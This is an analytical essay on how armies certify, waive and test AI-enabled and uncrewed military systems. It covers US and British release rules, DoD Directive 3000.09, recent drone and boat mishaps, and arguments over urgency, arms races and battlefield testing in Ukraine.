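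British practice puts the decision closer to the people who run the activity. The Ministry of Defence appoints duty holders at several levels of command for activities that put lives at serious risk, and holds them personally accountable for that risk. A duty holder who can't show that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable must stop the activity or refer the decision to a more senior duty holder.

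An American acquisition official mainly judges the truck, while a British duty holder judges a particular use of it. The British approach seems better suited to the ambush, because the danger there depends on the road, the enemy and the people nearby. But a duty holder in the field may not know that engineers retrained the truck's vision component last week. An army needs both judgements, and it needs someone to tell the duty holder when engineers change the truck.

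### Release for testing, training and operations

American soldiers can't use new equipment until the Army grants a "materiel release", certifying that the equipment is safe, that it meets its performance requirements, and that the Army can maintain and supply it. Mutuel's 2024 briefing from an Army safety office, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, distinguishes between use in demonstrations and testing, use in training, and use in operations.

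The safety certification covers soldiers who operate the equipment as intended in its intended environment. During testing, engineers who know the truck's faults may stand nearby with remote stops. In training, the truck will encounter tired drivers who have never read its test reports, and in operations it will encounter people who want to destroy it. Evidence that supports its release for testing may therefore be too weak for training, and evidence from training may be too weak for operations. An earlier U.S. Army regulation also allowed conditional releases, which let the Army field equipment before it had met every requirement for a full release.

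Mutuel warned that the Army's safety requirements were probably not adapted to AI. The Army had assessed equipment risk separately from operational risk, but with AI the two depend on each other, so Mutuel expected the Army to combine them. Units that receive AI systems would have to monitor them and report what they find. The safety office expected to handle releases of AI only if a person can override its decisions. The truck could stop meeting that condition in the middle of a delivery if a jammer cuts its radio link.

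The Army has since replaced this process. McCallum (2026), in *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*, describes a six-month trial with 26 programmes, including a control group. Participants were exempt from the old policy. Each programme first assessed how much risk it could tolerate, considering how urgently the equipment was needed, how complex it was, how long it was expected to last and how many units would receive it. The programme then chose relevant requirements from a library and agreed with safety, testing and supply staff on the evidence it would provide.

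According to McCallum, the trial reduced paperwork and sped up decisions, and one drone programme delivered its equipment more than eight months sooner. McCallum, who leads this policy for the Army, gives no mishap figures, and six months would be too short to learn much about rare mishaps anyway.

The new method also requires someone to think of each test and justify including it. Under the old checklist, a test of the truck's brakes on wet clay was included unless someone justified leaving it out. The change should eliminate a lot of pointless work, but if nobody thinks of a hazard, the programme may have no requirement that covers it.

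Authority to release equipment has moved to portfolio acquisition executives, who are also responsible for delivering it. McCallum argues that this gives the same person both authority and accountability. That works if the executive is held as accountable for a dangerous truck as for a late one. But everyone can see a delay immediately, while a rare failure may take years to appear, by which time the executive may have another job.

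### The senior review of autonomous weapons

If the army put a gun on the truck and let the truck select its own targets, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 would apply. The department requires three senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapons need a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

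At the first review, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that the programme plans realistic tests that include possible enemy action. At the second, they check the test results and the legal review. They also need evidence that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive contains no numerical limit on failures. It requires the under secretary for research to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

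Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by firing at objects such as incoming missiles.
- Supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles in a similar way.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for instance by disabling their electronics.

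Weapons exempt from the senior review still go through the Department's ordinary approvals. An armed truck that only shot down drones attacking its convoy, with an operator supervising, might be exempt. If a commander then wanted it to fire at people as well, it would need the review. Calling the truck a prototype wouldn't avoid this, because the directive counts a prototype as fielded when it is in operational use, which doesn't include tests, exercises or experiments.

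A weapon that has passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. What counts as "substantial" is a matter of judgement. If developers update the software every fortnight, 26 small changes could add up to a very different weapon within a year, even if no single update seemed to need a review. Reviewers could guard against this by comparing each update with the version they approved instead of the previous one.

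In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The provision doesn't define urgent need, set a time limit, or require the Deputy Secretary to record reasons or attach conditions.

The waiver covers only the senior review. The directive still requires testing, a legal review, and a design that lets people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. A weapon with a waiver might therefore have passed every test, but three officials with different responsibilities would not have jointly decided that the results were good enough for its intended use. Their decision matters most when the results are ambiguous, which is likely if the need is urgent and testers have had little time.

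### When a flawed system might save lives

The Department of Defense's guidebook leaves open whether commanders can ethically use a system that is partly untested and has already misbehaved but might save lives in an upcoming operation.

The answer may not need to be a simple yes or no. In an invented example, a unit plans 200 deliveries. With human drivers, it expects to lose one soldier per 50 deliveries, or four in total. In 300 daytime test runs, the driverless truck swerved off the road three times for no apparent reason. Suppose that one swerve in ten would kill a bystander, and that 140 of the deliveries will be by day and 60 at night.

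By day, the truck would cause about 0.14 deaths instead of 2.8. Even if it swerved on 2.6 per cent of runs, roughly the tests' upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, it would cause fewer than 0.4. The case for using it by day is strong. At night, 1.2 soldiers would die with human drivers, but nobody knows how often the truck would swerve because nobody has tested it in the dark.

The army only needs to know whether the truck swerves on fewer than 20 per cent of night runs, the rate at which it would cause 1.2 deaths at night. If the truck completes 14 night runs without swerving, testers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is lower. If the army gives a bystander's death twice the weight of a soldier's, the threshold falls to 10 per cent and testers need 29 runs. Either series might take only a night or two. Urgency can justify weaker evidence than usual, but it rarely justifies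 skipping a quick and decisive test.

These calculations assume that the real operation resembles the tests. If all three swerves happened when the truck lost its satellite signal, an enemy with a jammer could cause one on every delivery, and the one per cent rate would not apply in combat. Engineers should therefore investigate the cause of each swerve before anyone relies on the average. The benefit is also uncertain, because commanders may have overestimated losses among human drivers or overlooked a safer crewed option, such as a different road.

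Limiting the truck to daytime deliveries also fits the Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI. One requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within them. Another requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. A daytime truck with a working remote stop could meet both, but a truck with permission to drive anywhere could not meet the first. However, the Department acknowledges that it has no established standards for testing whether a system follows these principles.

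### What a responsible waiver would record

A waiver should turn this reasoning into conditions that other people can check. Existing rules supply some of the entries, such as the number of people exposed, from explosives waivers, and the limit on units, from laser exemptions. For the truck, suppose the criterion allows fewer than one swerve per 1,000 deliveries. A waiver might contain the following:

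| Entry | Example for the truck |
|---|---|
| Criterion waived | Fewer than one swerve per 1,000 deliveries |
| System | Twelve trucks with one named version of the software |
| Scope | One supply route, by day, for up to 140 deliveries |
| Reason | Human drivers die on one delivery in 50 |
| Evidence | Three swerves in 300 daytime runs, with their causes; no night runs |
| People at risk | Escort troops and the residents of three villages |
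| Precautions | Lower speed near houses, and an escort with a remote stop |
| Expiry | After 30 days or at the next software update, whichever comes first |
| Monitoring | An engineer examines every swerve and a daily sample of video |
| Withdrawal | After any injury, or after five swerves |
| Authority | The official who accepts the risk, and an officer who can suspend the waiver |

The limit of five swerves would seldom lead to the withdrawal of trucks that perform as they did in the tests, but it would usually catch trucks that are much worse. If the trucks perform as they did in the tests, they should swerve once or twice in 140 deliveries and have only about a one per cent chance of reaching five. If they are five times worse, that chance rises to more than 80 per cent. A lower limit would catch more bad trucks but also cause more false alarms.

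The daily sample of video is meant to catch failures that nobody reports. Soldiers will notice when a truck leaves the road, but they may miss its failure to detect a man who jumped out of its way. If a waiver were based only on reported incidents, that delivery would count as a success.

An expiry date forces someone to review the evidence only if renewal isn't automatic. If officials renew a 30-day waiver every month for two years, it works like an exemption. Each renewal should depend on new evidence, such as the results of the missing night runs. The officer who can suspend the waiver also shouldn't be responsible for getting ammunition to the front by morning.

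### Permission by degrees

The Department of Defense recommends a more systematic way to grant limited permission, called task-based certification. Testers judge whether the system can perform particular tasks, instead of passing or failing it on each of a long list of requirements. They break a mission into tasks and subtasks, build realistic scenarios that include threats and unexpected events, and measure results such as accuracy, time and safety. Like a human trainee, the system can earn certificates for some tasks while it is still learning others. Testers withhold a certificate for a task if the system hasn't shown that it can be trusted with it.

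The truck might first be certified to follow a crewed lorry by day on a closed road, then to drive there alone, then to pass through villages by day, and finally to drive at night. In the Department's dilemma, it could be sent to the front certified only for daytime driving. Under the invented figures, that would prevent more than half of the soldiers' deaths without exposing anyone to its untested night driving.

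The comparison with human training has limits. A driver who has passed one test in a town and another on a dark road can usually drive through a town at night. Learned software may handle each condition separately but fail when they occur together. Testers therefore have to certify the software for important combinations of conditions, which takes many more tests. They also have to decide which certificates remain valid after a software update.

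A task score can also hide a dangerous failure. If the truck delivers its cargo on time in 98 runs out of 100 but hits someone in one of them, its average still looks excellent. Making the safety criterion a condition of every certificate would be better than averaging it with speed and accuracy.

The Department of Defense lists further drawbacks. Realistic scenarios take time and money to build, and experts may disagree about whether a system handled a complex decision well. The method also assumes that the system will keep improving, which isn't true of every programme. A certificate protects people only if it limits what a unit can do. A unit that is short of ammunition at dusk will be tempted to send a truck that is certified only for daytime use. The army could block the truck from starting after dark unless an officer overrides the block and gives a reason. It could then use the overrides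 to track how often units exceed their permission.

### Institutions and law since 2025

These safeguards depend on people with the time and independence to apply them. In May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational testing across the Defense Department. The order left 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half the previous total. Hegseth said the office had redundant functions and the cut would save more than $300 million a year.

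Under Directive 3000.09, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves operational test plans for the Department of Defense's largest weapon programmes and others under its oversight. It also sets standards for collecting data after fielding and decides when new operating states need further tests. Because Congress created the office by law, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was able to cut its staff but could not abolish it. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the smaller staff can still examine plans thoroughly, but software that changes every few weeks needs more of this work than a weapon that stays the same for years.

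The Department has also reorganised its oversight of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In August 2025, the chief AI officer, who had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, was placed under the Department's research under secretary. In January 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum calling for an "AI first" force, new timelines for development and measures of how AI affects missions.

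The memorandum also tells the Department to use AI models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Such policies are often the developer's own rules on what customers may do with a model. They can serve as safety criteria, for instance when a developer forbids uses for which it considers its model too unreliable. Without them, the Department has to identify and enforce such limits itself. As GAO describes it, the memorandum doesn't cancel the ethical principles or the testing requirements, but it puts more pressure on programmes to move quickly.

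Testing policy is also changing, though slowly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compares the Department's policies with practices at leading companies, which involve testers early, test repeatedly, ask users for feedback and use digital twins (detailed virtual copies of a product). The Department's policies for urgent purchases and software included some of these practices, but the policies that govern most weapons spending largely did not.

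GAO made 13 recommendations. The Department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which would have had the Navy require continuing feedback from users. All 13 were still open in March 2026, and officials planned to finish the revisions between the end of 2026 and January 2028. The recommendations are mainly meant to deliver weapons sooner, but involving testers early would also help with safety. A tester who sees the truck's design before anyone builds it can ask for a separate circuit for the remote stop while it is still cheap to add.

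In its October 2026 report, GAO also examined whether AI projects follow the Department's guidance. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports the results of a survey of ten officials on ten projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Department's tenets of responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which is less worrying because teams are supposed to look for risks.

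The survey covered only ten projects, too few to show how common these problems are. According to GAO, the Department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not have a monitoring plan yet.

The status of the tenets may be a bigger problem than the survey results. They come from a 2021 memorandum, and the director of the GAO review told NPR that they are not a formal instruction. A project can therefore depart from them without a waiver, and nobody has to give a reason, set an end date or accept the risk by name. The division that helps projects follow the tenets had authority to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February. GAO recommended that the Department address the shortage and define roles in the forum where its components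 discuss these issues. The Department agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

Directive 3000.09 is binding policy, but the Department can rewrite it. The president ordered an update in June 2026, which was due in September. The senior review and the Deputy Secretary's waiver both come from the January 2023 text, so the update could change either.

The draft defence bill that a Senate committee endorsed in June would, if enacted, write the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. A defence secretary could then no longer remove it by revising a directive, and only Congress could repeal it or authorise exceptions. The Department would probably still have a lot of freedom to decide what level of judgement is "appropriate" for a given weapon.

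## Arguments for looser and stricter limits on uncrewed and urgently needed systems

Whatever the law ends up requiring, officials will keep hearing that limits should be looser because an uncrewed system has nobody on board to protect, or because troops need the system now. Critics reply that a supposed race with China is weakening safety standards that took decades to build.

### Nobody on board

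Josh Wallin of CNAS wants the Department of Defense to adapt its test safety policies to autonomous systems, where the risk to human life is different, partly to make testing more efficient. Wallin accepts that large systems can still do financial and operational damage when they fail. As a case for looser limits, this proposal needs four premises:

1. Many test safety rules protect the people on board.
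2. An uncrewed system has nobody on board.
3. Those rules don't protect anyone else.
4. Following them takes time or makes the test less informative.

If all four are true, testers can drop the rules and learn more without endangering anyone.

The first premise holds better for aircraft than for trucks. Aircraft testers follow many rules that protect pilots, such as limits on g-force, while rules for ground vehicles more often protect people outside them. Even for aircraft, some of the most important limits, such as the casualty limit for the cargo drone, are not meant to protect a pilot.

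The second premise often fails during testing because people are still exposed. The X-62A carried a safety pilot, and uncrewed boats need people to tow them. Suppose a crewed truck carries two soldiers during a test, while a driverless truck needs an escort vehicle carrying four people. The driverless test exposes more people, although it may well be safer because the escort can keep its distance.

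Rules also tend to protect several groups at once, which is a problem for the third premise. A speed limit on a test track makes a crash less dangerous for the driver, but it also gives a mechanic time to get out of the way. Testers who dropped the limit because the cab was empty would also remove the mechanic's protection.

The fourth premise is plausible. Wallin, for example, describes pilots who cut short the X-62A's tests and so lost information. But skipping a precaution can also waste time. The Air Force stopped flying one type of uncrewed fighter for six weeks after one crashed in April 2026.

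A narrower argument for looser limits on uncrewed systems still holds. Testers can sort the rules by whom they protect and drop those that protect only an onboard crew. This fits the CNAS recommendation, which describes the risk to life as different, not simply lower. A broader policy could remove some rules and add others for support crews.

Civilian regulators have faced a similar complaint. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that a National Academies committee criticised the FAA for a risk culture that was "too often overly conservative", especially about drones. In one case from the committee's report, an Australian lifeguard who was still getting used to a drone used it to drop an inflatable device to two swimmers in trouble. But the committee also wanted regulators to consider the added risk to people on the ground and in crewed aircraft. Test flights create that risk too, and they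 rarely have the immediate benefit of a rescue.

### Who was in danger in recent test mishaps

Three incidents with US Navy boats off California in 2025 help test these premises. In May, more than a dozen uncrewed boats using Lattice, control software from the defence company Anduril, failed to follow their instructions during an exercise and automatically idled as a result, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Personnel towed boats ashore until nine the next morning. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* quotes the same newspaper on a follow-up report, in which four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

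On 23 June, an uncrewed boat capsized the support boat that was towing it out of a harbour. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports the Navy's preliminary finding that an "inadvertent command" started the uncrewed boat's engine, causing it to accelerate past the support boat and flip it. The captain was pulled from the water and declined medical attention. The Navy paused the activity for a safety stand-down and added new procedures. It didn't say whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command.

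The following month, one boat stalled during a test meant to showcase the Department's best autonomous boats. While officials tried to fix its software, a second boat hit it from the side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters cites a person with direct knowledge of the matter who blamed both the capsizing and the collision on human error combined with software failures, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. If that is right, the June stand-down left important problems unfixed. Better towing procedures couldn't have prevented the July collision, but a rule against resuming tests until engineers had found and corrected the software failures might have.

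Aircraft have had mishaps too. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes how a Ghost X, a small reconnaissance helicopter, spun out of control near soldiers in Germany in January 2025. That November, two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed during Air Force tests in Florida, one after diving 8,000 feet. According to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*, an August test of the company's Anvil, which intercepts other drones, caused a 22-acre fire in Oregon.

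The uncrewed fighter that crashed shortly after take-off in April 2026 was a YFQ-42A, designed to fly alongside crewed jets. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president said the autopilot was a new design, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

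The answers in the last column below are judgements based on fairly brief public accounts.

| Mishap | Reported cause | Who was exposed | Would a stricter limit have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost X crash, January 2025 | Rotor problem | Nearby soldiers | Not the crash, but more distance would have protected the soldiers |
| Boats stop, May 2025 | Software fault | Towing crews | Partly: a trial with two or three boats would have left fewer to tow |
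| Support boat capsizes, June 2025 | Unintended engine command | The support boat's captain | Very probably, if crews had to disconnect the engine before towing |
| Boats collide, July 2025 | Software failures and human error | Anyone close to the stalled boat | Probably, if all boats had to stop when one stalled and the stop signal used a separate link |
| Interceptor crash, August 2025 | Unclear | Neighbours, firefighters and property | Perhaps not the crash, but cleared ground might have contained the fire |
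| Altius crashes, November 2025 | Unclear | Apparently nobody | Impossible to tell without the cause |
| YFQ-42A crash, April 2026 | Autopilot error | Apparently nobody | Possibly, with an independent check of weight and balance |

The YFQ-42A crash supports the CNAS argument. The crash destroyed the aircraft and would have put a pilot in serious danger, but it hurt nobody. A company spokesman told reporters safeguards had "worked as intended" (The EurAsian Times, 2026).

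The capsized support boat, however, is an argument for stricter limits. Its captain needed protection because the boat on the other end of the tow rope had no crew. A person at the controls might have noticed the engine start and shut it off. Armies that remove the crew from a vehicle therefore need to review their rules for towing, recovery and repair, and may have to tighten them.

These cases don't give an accident rate, because journalists chose them and the total number of tests is unknown. The total matters because seven mishaps would be alarming in a hundred tests but might be a good record in ten thousand. Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, reports Anduril's reply that it runs thousands of tests a year and that the press had picked out a few isolated failures.

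### The cost of waiting

The argument from urgency applies to crewed and uncrewed systems alike. Suppose a new system would save *s* lives a month and a test would delay it by *T* months. The delay costs *sT* lives. In return, the test has a probability *p* of revealing a fault that would otherwise kill *N* people before anyone corrected it. The test saves lives on balance if

pN > sT

Suppose the supply truck would save two soldiers a month, and a three-month test has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a fault that would kill 40 people. The test would save four lives on average, but the delay would lead to six deaths, so the army should send the truck to the front. If the same test took one month, the delay would lead to only two deaths and the army should wait. Closer monitoring at the front would strengthen the case for early use, because somebody would notice the fault sooner and it would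 kill fewer people (a lower *N*).

The weak point is *s*, since a system that doesn't work saves nobody, however early it arrives. Anduril defends its rapid approach by arguing that an "85 percent solution" today is far better than a perfect one that comes too late. That depends on what happens in the other 15 per cent of cases. If a reconnaissance drone fails on 15 flights in 100, the army loses some drones, but if a truck fails to stop for 15 people in 100, it could kill them. Urgency is therefore generally a better reason to relax a performance requirement than a safety criterion.

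Another argument is that some faults appear only in combat. Anduril sent about 40 Ghost drones to Ukraine early in the war, and they performed poorly under Russian jamming. The company redesigned the drone and delivered the Ghost X in December 2023. It says electronic warfare had left many drones, not only its own, with hit rates of 10 to 15 per cent.

But testers could have found at least part of this problem on a range. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. Testers can jam satellite navigation outside combat. They can't easily reproduce a jamming method they haven't yet encountered, so the best use of combat data may be to improve the next range test. Combat experience also doesn't replace ordinary testing. The Ghost X that crashed in Germany, more than a year after the model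 reached Ukraine, had a rotor problem.

### Trials at the front in Ukraine

In July 2025, Brave1, a defence technology organisation backed by the Ukrainian government, opened a programme called "Test in Ukraine" to foreign companies. Euronews (2025) described it as a way to test prototypes on the battlefield in real time, but the process is more gradual than that suggests. According to Innovation Agency Lithuania's *Testing opportunities in Ukraine*, after a company applies, its product is assessed for suitability, and then the format and conditions of the test are agreed. The product is tested only after these steps, in real or near-real conditions. The company can send its own staff or hand the product over to Brave1 and receive a report.

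The 2026 article *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons* describes a similar sequence. Companies with a permit start at a proving ground in near-combat conditions, and Brave1 then puts them in touch with soldiers who recommend changes. Only some companies get data from front-line use. According to UNITED24 Media, hundreds of companies had applied by then and dozens were running tests, some of them on the battlefield.

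The programme's main advantage may be speed rather than looser limits. The head of Brave1 said that companies don't have to wait months for testing permits (Kohanets, 2025, *Ukraine's Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms to Trial Drones*). Other countries could copy the faster permits and the direct contact between engineers and soldiers without weakening any safety criteria.

Trials at the front reveal common problems well. If nine out of ten drones lose their way as soon as they are jammed, the unit can tell without statistics that they don't work. Soldiers can also find out whether they can launch the drone with cold hands and whether its batteries last long enough.

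The trials are much worse at measuring how often a system fails, and why. Suppose a unit launches 100 attack drones, sees 30 hit their targets and 30 miss, and loses track of the other 40. The hit rate could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. A missing drone may have had a software fault, or the enemy may have shot it down or jammed it, and engineers can't recover the wreck to find out. If the drone hit a farmhouse ten kilometres away, the unit may never learn of it.

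When a unit stops using a poor drone, it also stops recording the drone's failures, so later figures come from units that had better results. TechCrunch reports that troops from Ukraine's security service stopped using Altius drones in 2024 after finding that they crashed and missed their targets. The British defence ministry, however, told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with the Altius drones it had recently received. Both accounts could be accurate, since the two organisations may have used different versions for different jobs. Ukraine restricts information about how well weapons perform, so outsiders can't compare the two organisations' results.

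Even a complete record goes out of date, because the enemy adapts. A drone that gets through Russian jamming in May might fail in August. Results also may not apply to other armed forces. Ukraine's drone boats are mostly remote-controlled, according to Reuters, whereas the US Navy wants boats that operate in swarms without human command. Ukraine's successes are therefore weak evidence about autonomous navigation. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, said in December 2026 that American forces need to learn the lessons that suit the way they fight (Altman, 2026, *Navy’s Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight*).

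Testing in Ukraine also raises a question of fairness, because Ukrainian soldiers take some of the risk of trying out weapons that companies will later sell to armies at peace. The soldiers have more reason to accept this than most people, because they get new equipment early and are already in danger, but civilians near the front have had less say.

### Khlaaf and Myers West on arms races

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make the most direct case against loosening limits. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and write mainly about foundation models, general-purpose AI models that developers adapt to many tasks. They argue that AI developers are using a supposed arms race with China to justify faster military adoption with lower safety and security thresholds.

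Their main historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on commercial nuclear power. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should be no greater than the everyday risks people accept, which he put at about one death a year per 10,000 people. He also held that technologists in a democracy should measure risks but let society's decision-makers judge which are acceptable.

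Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the United States didn't abandon safety thresholds for nuclear technology during a real arms race, so it shouldn't abandon them for AI because of a supposed one. Nobody with democratic authority has yet set such thresholds for AI, and developers with an interest in selling it have set their own instead. If the armed forces adopt unreliable models to stay ahead of China, an enemy can exploit the models' weaknesses, which leaves the country less secure.

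The inequality above also helps to explain why a race differs from a war. Suppose there is only a 1 per cent chance that the army will be fighting during the three months of testing. Early fielding would then save 0.06 lives on average instead of six. But a fault in the truck can also kill people in peacetime exercises. If the fault would kill four people and testing has a 10 per cent chance of finding it, testing would save 0.4 lives on average, so the army should test. An argument from urgency that is convincing in Ukraine may therefore be weak in a country at peace.

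Supporters of early fielding can reply that it might deter the war and so save far more lives than this calculation includes. That is possible, but nobody knows how large the effect would be, and weapons that don't work may not deter an enemy who finds out.

The historical comparison is less convincing for military equipment than for power stations. Khlaaf and Myers West cite MIL-STD-882 as a standard that defines thresholds for acceptable risk. But the standard lets a sufficiently senior official accept even a High risk without public deliberation. An official who accepts more risk because of a war may therefore be following established practice. The objection is stronger when no official openly accepts the risk and a programme treats competition with China as a reason to skip the analysis.

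Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how developers evaluate their models. They argue that developers have borrowed engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but changed their meanings, and often don't specify what the model is for. Without a specific use, there are no specific hazards to test for. A model might score 95 per cent on a general reasoning test and still route a convoy over a bridge that collapsed last week. The score doesn't measure how often this would happen or whether the model would detect that its map was old.

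One reply is to build better tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* calls for standard benchmarks that reflect military missions, and notes that the Department lacks enforceable ones for AI safety. A Lawfare article similarly recommends field-specific benchmarks, combined with deliberate attempts to make the system fail and testing throughout its life. Such tests would answer part of the objection, but they would still have to measure failures that hurt people, and someone would have to decide how many of those failures to accept.

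Another reply, from within the Department, is *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which argues that clear requirements can make fielding faster because developers know what evidence they need. It calls for approval to depend on continued checks after fielding. But it also says that developers often ignore the existing literature on safety when building AI systems, which is close to what Khlaaf and Myers West allege. It warns that separate reviews can each pass a system and miss a fault that involves the areas covered by more than one of them. For example, a safety board might find a robot mechanically reliable without realising that a misleading image could make it move dangerously. The breakdowns between the Navy boats' onboard and external software may have been a fault of this kind.

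Comparisons with people are more sharply disputed. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to approve a driverless truck merely because it crashes less often than a soldier does. But a commander who must send either a driverless truck or a human driver through an ambush has to compare them. It makes sense to use the comparison for that choice and to keep separate limits on failures that no human driver would cause.

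### Shanahan on haste and on testing by units

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was the first director of the Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. At the launch of the CNAS report in 2025, he warned that it is risky to field systems as fast as possible for fear of losing to China, because troops will find that the systems don't work as intended and the enemy will try to counter them. Air & Space Forces Magazine also reports that he thinks developers may have to update AI within hours or days in war. Otherwise, in his view, it will go stale or the enemy will corrupt it, and it could be worse than having no AI.

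These two views are compatible, because the warning is mostly about fielding a system that nobody has tested properly, while the need for fast updates arises once a system is in use. Shanahan suggested that units could do some of the testing of those updates themselves. A soldier might earn a special qualification to test AI, much as pilots graduate from the Air Force Weapons School, so that a unit wouldn't have to send every update back to a central test facility "in the heat of war".

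The best reply to the warning is that central testing doesn't prevent surprises either. Testers can spend a year preparing a system for a jammer that is out of date by the time they finish. In their 2025 article, *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin add that the Department is losing many of its most experienced testers as it speeds up, so a delayed system may not even get the thorough test that would justify the delay. The article warns against haste, but it also makes unit-level testing look more necessary.

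A unit that tests the truck when it needs it tonight isn't an independent judge of its safety, and it can't run many tests. If it completes 15 runs without a failure, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the truck fails on less than about 18 per cent of runs. If 20 units each get that result and pool their data, the 300 runs lower the figure to 1 per cent. But pooling works only if the units all use the same software in similar conditions, so units that each adapt the truck to their own sector lose most of the benefit.

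An army could split the testing between its units and a central team. Units would check whether an update performs its task on local roads against the local enemy, and could reject it at once. The central team would test any change to the stopping rule or the emergency brake, and would collect results from every unit. A unit could then respond to a new jammer within a day without being able to weaken the truck's protection for people on the road.

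### Looser tests and stricter fielding

Much of this dispute is about two separate decisions. Officials can loosen a test limit so that engineers learn more, which adds risk mainly for people near the test, whom testers can count, warn or move away. They can also field a system with less evidence, which adds risk for the soldiers who rely on it and for nearby civilians.

Someone can consistently support the first and oppose the second. Suppose that rules written for crewed vehicles limit the army to four test runs a week, and that without them it could do 12. In ten weeks, it would complete 120 runs instead of 40. If none failed, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 2.5 per cent instead of 7 per cent. The army could then demand stronger evidence without fielding the truck any later. If it instead stopped after 40 runs, it would finish testing in a little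 over three weeks, but with no more evidence about the truck than under the old rules.

The Air Force takes a similar position on the YFQ-42A. After the crash, it defended its strategy of accepting risk during acquisition and testing instead of in operations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). The officer in charge said the programme was set up for learning, even from "failing forward".

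That principle is reasonable, and the empty desert made it safe enough to follow. But the crash may not be the best example of it. A failure is justified when testers couldn't have learned the same lesson with less damage or expense. The aircraft came down just after take-off because of an error about its weight and centre of gravity, which engineers might have caught on the ground.

The two decisions can also be hard to separate. General Atomics had already built several YFQ-42As in low-rate production, so the Air Force was buying the aircraft while still finding basic faults in it. A manufacturer may treat a trial at the front in Ukraine as a test, but the drone is already in service for soldiers who depend on it to warn them of an attack. A practical way to tell testing from fielding is to ask whether anyone outside the test team will be worse off if the system fails. If so, the system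 needs the evidence that fielding requires, whatever the programme calls the event.

Barrett (2026) reports in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* that the type of boat built by BlackSea, one of the two manufacturers involved in the 2025 collision, took part in its first live-fire exercise in July 2026. Altman reports that a boat from Saronic, the other manufacturer, recently rescued a downed F-16 pilot near the Strait of Hormuz. Although the collision between two empty boats was evidently not a good reason to abandon either programme, it justified finding out why their systems had stopped communicating and testing the correction before anyone added live weapons.
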